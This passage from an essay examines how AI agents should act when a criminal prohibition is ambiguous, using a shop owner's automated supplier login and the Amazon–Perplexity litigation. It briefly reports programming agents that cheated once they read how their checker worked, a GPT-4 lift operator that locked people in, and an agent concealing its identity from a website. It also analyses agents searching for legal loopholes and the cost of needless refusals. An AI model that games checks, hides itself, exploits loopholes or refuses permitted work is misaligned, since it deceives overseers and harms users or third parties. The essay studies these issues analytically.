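The town's legislature also had an advantage that real ones lack, because at regular intervals it received the lawsuits that existing law could not resolve, but this depends on people suing. In another version, which started with some basic laws, the workers' average welfare was 69.6 when going to court required fees and working time, compared with 74.7 when it did not. In the real world, people harmed by a new kind of scheme may not know that it has happened.

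A criminal code contains a limited number of ambiguities, so agents might eventually find most of them and force courts and legislatures to clear them up, which would improve the law. But Congress keeps passing new criminal laws, and every fix adds new wording to interpret. Clearing up the code could also take a long time, and agents could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

### Tax advisers and legislators can search too

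This may not be very new. Tax law has survived even though large accounting firms already employ specialists to look for favourable readings of the tax code, and a firm can sell one idea to many clients before a court considers it.

The tax system has survived large-scale searching for ambiguities partly because lawmakers and judges adapted, with disclosure rules, penalties for accountants and close attention to a tax law's purpose. Criminal law has few of these protections. Human advisers also have a licence and a reputation to lose, and they charge fees, so clients pay for a search only when enough money is at stake. The tax system is therefore good evidence that the law can withstand large-scale searching, but only when it has rules designed for that purpose.

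Legislators can use the same tools as loophole-seekers. Choi and colleagues cite *Shelter Check*, a 2022 article on using AI to find tax-minimisation strategies proactively. A finance ministry could use such a system as easily as a tax adviser. Some governments already draft laws with AI, including a Brazilian city that Kolt says did so in 2023. Badhe recommends testing procedural rules in a simulation before adopting them, and a legislature could do the same with a criminal bill by asking AI agents to look for ways to exploit the draft. This would catch many ambiguities with little effort, before anyone had acted on them.

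This may be the best defence available, but loophole-seekers still have the advantage. If a criminal code has 1,000 usable ambiguities and the legislature's agents find 95 per cent of them, 50 remain, and a loophole-seeker needs only one. Finding an ambiguity is also easier than resolving it. Somebody has to choose between the readings, and legislators sometimes leave a phrase unclear because they cannot agree on what it should mean. If they settle every doubt with a broader prohibition, the jogger has to stay at home after all. Kolt adds that if AI systems produce new rules too quickly, people may be unable to know what the law currently is. Closing gaps at that speed would defeat the fair notice that lenity is supposed to protect.

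Better enforcement would be of limited help. Kolt describes how AI agents could detect tax evasion and other offences that officials now miss. That would raise the expected penalty for people who guess wrong about a statute's meaning, but it would not make that meaning clearer. Kolt also warns that if officials punish every small infraction, people who want to challenge a law may face sanctions before they can make their case in court.

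New bills are the easiest place to start. Statutes already in force are harder, because legislators would need to know which doubtful readings agents are acting on, and the companies that run the agents have little reason to tell them unless they have to.

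## What rule an AI agent should follow when a prohibition is ambiguous

Legislators may take years to close the gaps that agents find. Until they do, it is largely up to developers what an agent does when a criminal prohibition has two reasonable readings and only one of them covers the planned act. They could choose among at least five conduct rules:

1. The acquittal rule: act whenever a court that applied lenity to the ambiguity would acquit.
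2. The forecast rule: predict how a court would actually rule, including the chance that it applies lenity, and act if the user would probably win.
3. The best-reading rule: leave lenity out, decide which reading the statute's text, structure and purpose support better, and act only if that reading permits the act.
4. The no-search rule: act on an ambiguity that turns up during a task, but never go looking for one.
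5. The ask-first rule: stop, explain the doubt and ask the principal, meaning the person or organisation the agent works for.

The employee at the database reasoned by the acquittal rule in 2019. The forecast rule uses the same reasoning but adds the odds.

### A login the website forbids

Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop asks an AI agent to log in to a supplier's website each night with her password and reorder any parts that are running low. The supplier's terms of use forbid automated access. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute in *Van Buren*, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" and obtain information from it. The agent's login is authorized on the narrow reading because the owner's account is valid, but on the broad reading only the supplier can authorize a login, and its terms don't permit automated ones.

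American courts have decided similar cases, but not this one. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website's owner may shut out another company even if users have willingly given that company their passwords. If the company carries on after a letter telling it to stop, it is accessing the site without authorisation. That ruling supports the broad reading, while the 2020 ruling that breaking a website's terms is not a crime supports the narrow one.

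The first appeal about an AI agent came from Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for users. In October 2025 Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop using Comet's agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued in November. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's store, finding strong evidence that Comet "accesses with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). About a week later the Ninth Circuit put her order on hold (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026), and on 4 August it set the order aside.

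The appeal depended on how Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. The user's browser loads the Amazon page. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Those servers never contact Amazon directly. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access. That word means a person, and the court regarded the assistant as a tool, however advanced.

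The court then used lenity to reinforce the conclusion it had already reached from the text, as courts often do. Because the same words create civil and criminal liability, it resolved any doubt in favor of Perplexity, the AI company, even though the suit was civil, much as the Supreme Court had resolved doubt against liability in the rifle-kit case. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make users criminals for helping Perplexity get in.

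Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon had also just begun to block Meta's agent, Muse, with a notice to customers that its conditions of use forbid unauthorised AI agents.

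None of this settles the shop owner's case. The Ninth Circuit looked at who accesses the site and, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains, did not focus on whether Perplexity had authorisation. If the user accesses the site, the question becomes whether she has authorisation. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments printed with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks whether Amazon could bring claims against its own customers.

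The design of her agent matters too. If it runs on the developer's servers and contacts the supplier from there, a court might treat it differently from Comet, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), which also points out that website owners can still enforce their terms by contract. The data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn under the computer statute, but a trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

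### Five answers to one request

Nobody knows the odds in the shop owner's case, so suppose they match the invented odds used earlier. She would then have a 52.5 per cent chance of winning in court, compared with 45 per cent without the rule of lenity.

| Rule | What the agent asks itself | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Acquittal | Would lenity, if it applied, clear her? | Logs in |
| Forecast | Would she probably win, lenity included? | Logs in, at 52.5% |
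| Best reading | Does the better reading permit this, leaving lenity aside? | Declines, at 45% |
| No search | Did I go looking for this doubt? | Logs in |
| Ask first | Is there a serious doubt? | Stops and asks her |

An agent that followed the acquittal rule would have kept shopping at Amazon the day after Judge Chesney's order. The order adopted the broad reading of the statute, but because other judges prefer the narrow one, it would only confirm that the statute is ambiguous. The rule therefore gives an agent more freedom as judges disagree more, which is a poor way to treat a court's warning.

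The forecast rule at least changes with the rulings. It would probably have barred an agent built like Comet from acting in March and allowed it in August, and it is hard to call that a fault when the courts had changed direction. But for the shop owner, the result depends on which judge she gets, even though the statute and the website are the same. If judges in doubt apply lenity only one time in ten, her chance falls to 46.5 per cent and the agent declines. If they apply it nine times in ten, her chance is 58.5 per cent and the agent logs in.

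The best-reading rule differs from the forecast rule only if lenity raises the user's chances above 50 per cent. If lenity always adds 7.5 points, that happens only when her chances without it are between 42.5 and 50 per cent. The two rules agree outside this narrow range, so the certainty the agent needs before acting matters much more than whether it counts lenity. If a developer told the agent to act only when it was 80 per cent sure, it would not log in under either rule.

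The no-search rule lets the agent log in because the shop owner wanted brake pads and the agent came across the supplier's terms while trying to get them. The rule would stop an agent that was asked for a legal way to copy a competitor's price list and searched the statutes until it found a doubtful phrase. There is a good statistical reason for treating the two cases differently, since a reading picked from hundreds probably looks better than it is. But the rule does not depend on how likely a reading is to succeed, so an agent that stumbled on one with a 10 per cent chance would be free to act on it.

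The rule also needs to distinguish looking for doubt about what is prohibited from looking for what is permitted. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that operate agents not to connect their own servers directly to other people's websites. A developer that rebuilds its product to follow that advice is looking for a favourable arrangement, but it is relying on something a court has decided. Holmes would have let it go right up to the line the court drew.

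Under the ask-first rule, the agent tells the shop owner that the supplier forbids automated access, that no court has settled whether this makes the login a crime, and that the supplier might also sue her. She can then order by hand, ask the supplier for permission or tell the agent to carry on. The last option is difficult because she can accept a risk to herself but can't give permission on the supplier's behalf. In March, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the judge found that Amazon had not authorised Comet's access, even if the user had. If the user's consent is always enough, the ask-first rule allows everything the acquittal rule allows, provided the user agrees first.

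The agent could also identify itself to the supplier. Much of Amazon's complaint was about concealment. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use the label that identifies a browser to a website, which would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. If the shop owner's agent identifies itself and the supplier lets it in, that is fairly good evidence of authorisation. If the supplier blocks it, the agent has met a closed gate of the kind that mattered in *Van Buren*, and there is little doubt left. Identifying itself takes almost no effort and works a little like disclosure on a tax return.

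An agent that announces itself does give website owners a lot of power. Amazon may want to keep out other companies' shopping agents for commercial reasons that have little to do with security, and Goldman expects owners to "overclaim" any right the law gives them. The shop owner might fairly ask why her supplier should decide how she uses its website.

### How much risk is undue

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) offer some guidance on how sure an agent should be. In *Law-Following AI*, they argue that AI agents should be loyal to their principals only within the law, refusing both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They want the law to require this in high-stakes settings, above all in government. They expect agents to be able to find the relevant laws, keep up with changes and consult lawyers in hard cases.

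That covers clear prohibitions. When a prohibition is ambiguous, they write that an agent must be able to tell whether an action "runs an undue risk of violating the law". This standard is incompatible with the acquittal rule, because an action can carry a large risk of breaking the law even when there is a respectable argument for the narrow reading. But "undue" could mean a risk of 5 per cent or 45, and it is unclear whether an agent should take lenity into account when estimating that risk. They also think an agent should sometimes ask human lawyers, but not every time it meets a legal question, since that would make it far less useful.

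O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report the suggestion that an agent could decide whether an act is legal by predicting what courts would do. This forecast rule includes lenity even if no one chose to include it, because an accurate forecast accounts for everything that influences judges. It also accounts for things that should not affect whether an act is legally permitted, such as the temperament of the judges in a particular district. A developer who wants an agent to follow the law, and trains it to forecast judgments, may get something closer to Holmes's bad man, who cares about the law only as a way to predict what courts will do to him.

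The workshop report adds that an agent should be able to explain its conclusions, because prediction is not enough. It describes the argument graph, a diagram that links each legal conclusion to the arguments for and against it. Researchers have drawn such graphs for trade secrets and for the ownership of wild animals. One could delete the step that relies on lenity and see whether the conclusion still stands, which would show whether the agent has an argument based on the text or was relying on a rule for judges.

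The participants also asked whether a law-following agent should be a textualist, who keeps to the words, or a purposivist, who asks what the law is for. In the shop owner's case, the textualist reading is stricter. Her supplier has not authorised her software, so a textualist could easily find the login "without authorization". The purpose of the statute, as the Ninth Circuit described it in August, is to stop hacking, and nobody would call it hacking to reorder brake pads with one's own password. Telling an agent to follow the spirit of the law will therefore sometimes make it more willing to act, although people tend to think of purpose as the stricter guide because a loophole-seeker typically respects the letter of a law and defeats its point.

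The participants also did not assume that stricter obedience is always better. Drivers resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they approve of. Automatic monitoring of European data-protection law could lead to aggressive enforcement of rules that officials rarely enforce, which legislators never intended. According to the report, an agent should "probably not" obey perfectly, at least for many laws.

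AI agents acting for a government are the exception. Few at the workshop disputed that the threat of lawsuits or punishment will restrain them less than it restrains the government's human staff. Waldron's point that officials need some authority for what they do also applies to these agents. If the police asked an agent to log in to the supplier's website with a password borrowed from a customer, the agent should require a positive legal basis for doing so, and a doubtful reading of a criminal statute does not provide one.

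### Five models read fifty-six rules

Leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, according to O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues. In an early list of principles, Anthropic told its models not to choose responses that "encourage or support illegal, violent, or unethical behavior". That instruction is clear enough when an act is obviously illegal, such as burglary, but it doesn't help an agent that can't tell whether an act is illegal.

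*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), which quotes that principle, reports a test of how consistently models apply written rules. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic had published for Claude and asked five open models whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that required the response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent of them.

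These figures count a single dissenter as disagreement. He and colleagues also measured how badly the models split, using entropy, which is zero when all the judges agree and rises as they divide more evenly:

H = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of judges who give each verdict. With base-2 logarithms, a 4–1 split among five judges has an entropy of 0.72, and a 3–2 split has an entropy of 0.97.

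They then took the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations, and told the models how to interpret the rules. They tried twelve methods: a narrow one modelled on textualism, a broad one modelled on purposivism, and ten based on more specific canons that judges use. Average disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no method. Giving them one usually reduced disagreement, though many methods helped with some rules and only a few helped with others.

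Changing only the method could also reverse a verdict on the same rule and conversation. Where the narrow and broad methods led to opposite answers, He and colleagues checked which one matched a model's answer without guidance. On average, all five models' answers matched the broad method more often, though on a few rules most models' answers matched the narrow method more often.

These results are limited evidence about statutes. The figures of 20 rules and 85 per cent describe disagreement among models that had no instructions on how to interpret the rules, so they do not show how often changing the method of interpretation would change the verdict. Rules about humanity's benefit are also much vaguer than the definitions of most crimes, and the models are small and old. Still, the experiment suggests that "follow the best reading" is not yet a single rule. Two agents with that instruction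 could give the shop owner opposite answers if one keeps to the words and the other considers hacking.

A developer therefore has to pick the method as well, and do so in advance. An agent that chooses a method for each statute can search through methods just as it can search through readings, and will usually find a method that gives the answer its user wants. Agreement among models doesn't prove that the method is good, since five models that all read narrowly can agree on a bad reading.

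A broad reading isn't always safe either. He and colleagues describe a conversation in which GPT-4 played a lift operator under the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not let humans come to harm. It had heard that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and when a couple asked to go down to the lobby, it locked them in.

### An agent that knows about lenity and ignores it

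The best-reading rule would restore something like Dan-Cohen's acoustic separation. The agent would ignore lenity when planning, but the user could still invoke it in court if a prosecutor disagreed with the agent's reading, because lenity does not depend on how the defendant's software made its plans.

Dan-Cohen's version depended on people not knowing the rule. Designers can't easily keep an agent ignorant of lenity, and an agent that had never heard of it would give bad legal advice. But they could train the agent not to treat lenity as a reason to act. People find it hard to disregard a rule that benefits them when they decide what to do. An agent has no prison sentence to fear, so it may be easier to train than the warehouse clerk who has heard of duress.

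This kind of separation also avoids most of the publicity objection, because the developer can publish the instruction and the agent can explain lenity to anyone who asks. Nobody obeys out of fear of a punishment that the courts would never impose. Singer's worry about a society of classes still applies, though less strongly, because a rich company could build an agent without the restriction while everyone else used the cautious one.

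A more serious difficulty is that American courts use lenity to decide what a statute means, so an agent that ignores it will sometimes refuse to do something the law permits. With the odds above, there is a 7.5 per cent chance that the shop owner will turn out to be within the law only because of lenity. This difficulty would disappear if legislatures adopted Nam's proposal and made lenity an excuse, because lenity would then no longer make any conduct lawful.

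That seems a tolerable drawback in most situations, because lenity rarely decides a case and the shop owner can still act for herself. It would be harder to defend in a country where courts applied lenity to every reasonable doubt about a statute's meaning, because the agent would be obeying a noticeably stricter criminal law than the one in force.

The training might not work. Many of the programming agents in Vaid's experiment cheated once they had read how the checker made its decisions. Developers could test for a similar problem by giving an agent a thousand requests that involve doubtful, identically worded statutes. They would tell it half the time that it is in Florida, where the code requires lenity, and half the time that it is in California, where the code rejects strict construction. An agent trained to ignore lenity should agree to about the same number of requests in both states,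 so if it agrees more often in Florida, lenity is still influencing its decisions. An agent trained to follow the forecast rule should agree more often in Florida.

On balance, an agent should start with the best-reading rule but not rely on it alone. It should interpret the prohibition by a method its developer has fixed beforehand. It may act without asking if the better reading clearly permits the act, and should decline if that reading clearly forbids it. If the answer is not clear either way, it should ask, and the range of cases in which it asks should be wider where a mistake could do serious harm or where somebody other than the user would be liable. An agent may list every possible reading for a user who wants to know the law, but under the no-search rule it should not build a plan around a doubtful reading that it went looking for. The shop owner's login, at 45 per cent, is not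 clear either way, so the agent should ask her, and should identify itself to the supplier if it goes ahead.

### What the user loses

The shop owner could log in by hand every night without breaking the supplier's ban on automation. She could also pay somebody to write a simple script and take the legal risk herself. An agent that refuses because the law is doubtful leaves her with less freedom than she would have without an agent. Judge Milan Smith had a similar concern in the Amazon case, writing in his opinion that keeping Perplexity out "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

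A lawyer or an employee who declines a doubtful order does not take away the client's or employer's liberty, as long as there is someone else to ask. An employee's refusal inconveniences one employer, but a developer's rule applies to millions of users on the same day, and no legislature has voted for it. If most software refused the same requests, the developer would in effect have enacted the broad reading of the prohibition.

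This is the main reason for the agent to ask rather than refuse. If the risk falls mostly on the shop owner, and the supplier can see the agent and block it, her informed consent should normally be enough. It should not be enough if the agent would be reading other people's records, as the employee at the database wanted to do, because those people have not consented.

One weakness of asking is that people stop reading the questions. If an agent does a hundred tasks a day and one in fifty involves a doubtful rule, it will interrupt its user twice a day, and by the second week she will probably approve everything. So the agent has to ask only when a doubt is both real and important, and deciding that takes some of the legal judgment that asking was supposed to replace.

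### Telling a search from an accident

The no-search rule depends on why an agent arrived at an ambiguity, and motives are hard to prove. The judges in the Amazon case were unsure whether an AI agent can have a motive at all. Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia.

Developers may not need to answer him, because they can look at what the agent did. Its records may show that it opened the supplier's website, came across the terms of use and then looked up the statute, or that it compared forty statutes before choosing a website. Developers can also rerun the task, as they couldn't with a human planner, after rewriting the doubtful phrase so that it plainly forbids the act. The shop owner's agent would still go to the supplier's login page but stop there. An agent that had planned around the phrase would go somewhere else from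 the start.

The user's motive is harder to detect. Someone could ask one agent for a list of gaps in the computer statute, which a researcher might also do for good reasons, and then simply tell a second agent to log in somewhere. The second agent would encounter the ambiguity without having looked for it. The combined rule would still require that agent to weigh the odds and ask, which catches some of these cases, but a patient user will get around it.

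Records can also mislead, or at least be disputed. According to Constantin, Amazon now says that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted. If two large companies with expert lawyers can disagree about how one shopping assistant works, an ordinary prosecutor will struggle to reconstruct what an agent was looking for.

### Lawful acts that never happen

Unnecessary caution also does more harm when many agents exercise it. Suppose a million people ask their agents for a login like the shop owner's, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the statute permits it. If every agent refuses, there is an 80 per cent chance that all million refusals were unnecessary. The people who lose most may be those doing something useful. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute in support of Perplexity,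 warned that liability would chill journalism and research. An agent that refused whenever it was in doubt would have had the same effect on the researchers who wanted to test job websites for discrimination.

Either error can be dangerous. The workshop report gives the example of autonomous weapons, which endanger civilians if their rules for choosing targets are too permissive, and endanger the soldiers who depend on them if the rules are too cautious. Few tasks carry such serious risks in both directions. For the shop owner, a needless refusal means ten minutes of typing each night.

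A less obvious drawback of caution is that if every agent treats an ambiguous rule as a prohibition, the ambiguity could last for decades or never be resolved. The Ninth Circuit ruled on AI agents only because Perplexity carried on after Amazon had told it to stop. If every agent had stayed out of Amazon's store, there would have been no lawsuit, and developers would still be guessing about browsers like Comet.

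Somebody can ask for a ruling without breaking the law first, though, as the researchers did in 2016. A developer is in a better position to do this than they were. If its agents stop and ask about the same phrase ten thousand times in a month, the developer knows that the phrase is unclear, roughly how many people it affects and what they were trying to do. It could take one representative case to court or send the figures to the legislature, which now has no good way to find out which ambiguities in its laws matter.
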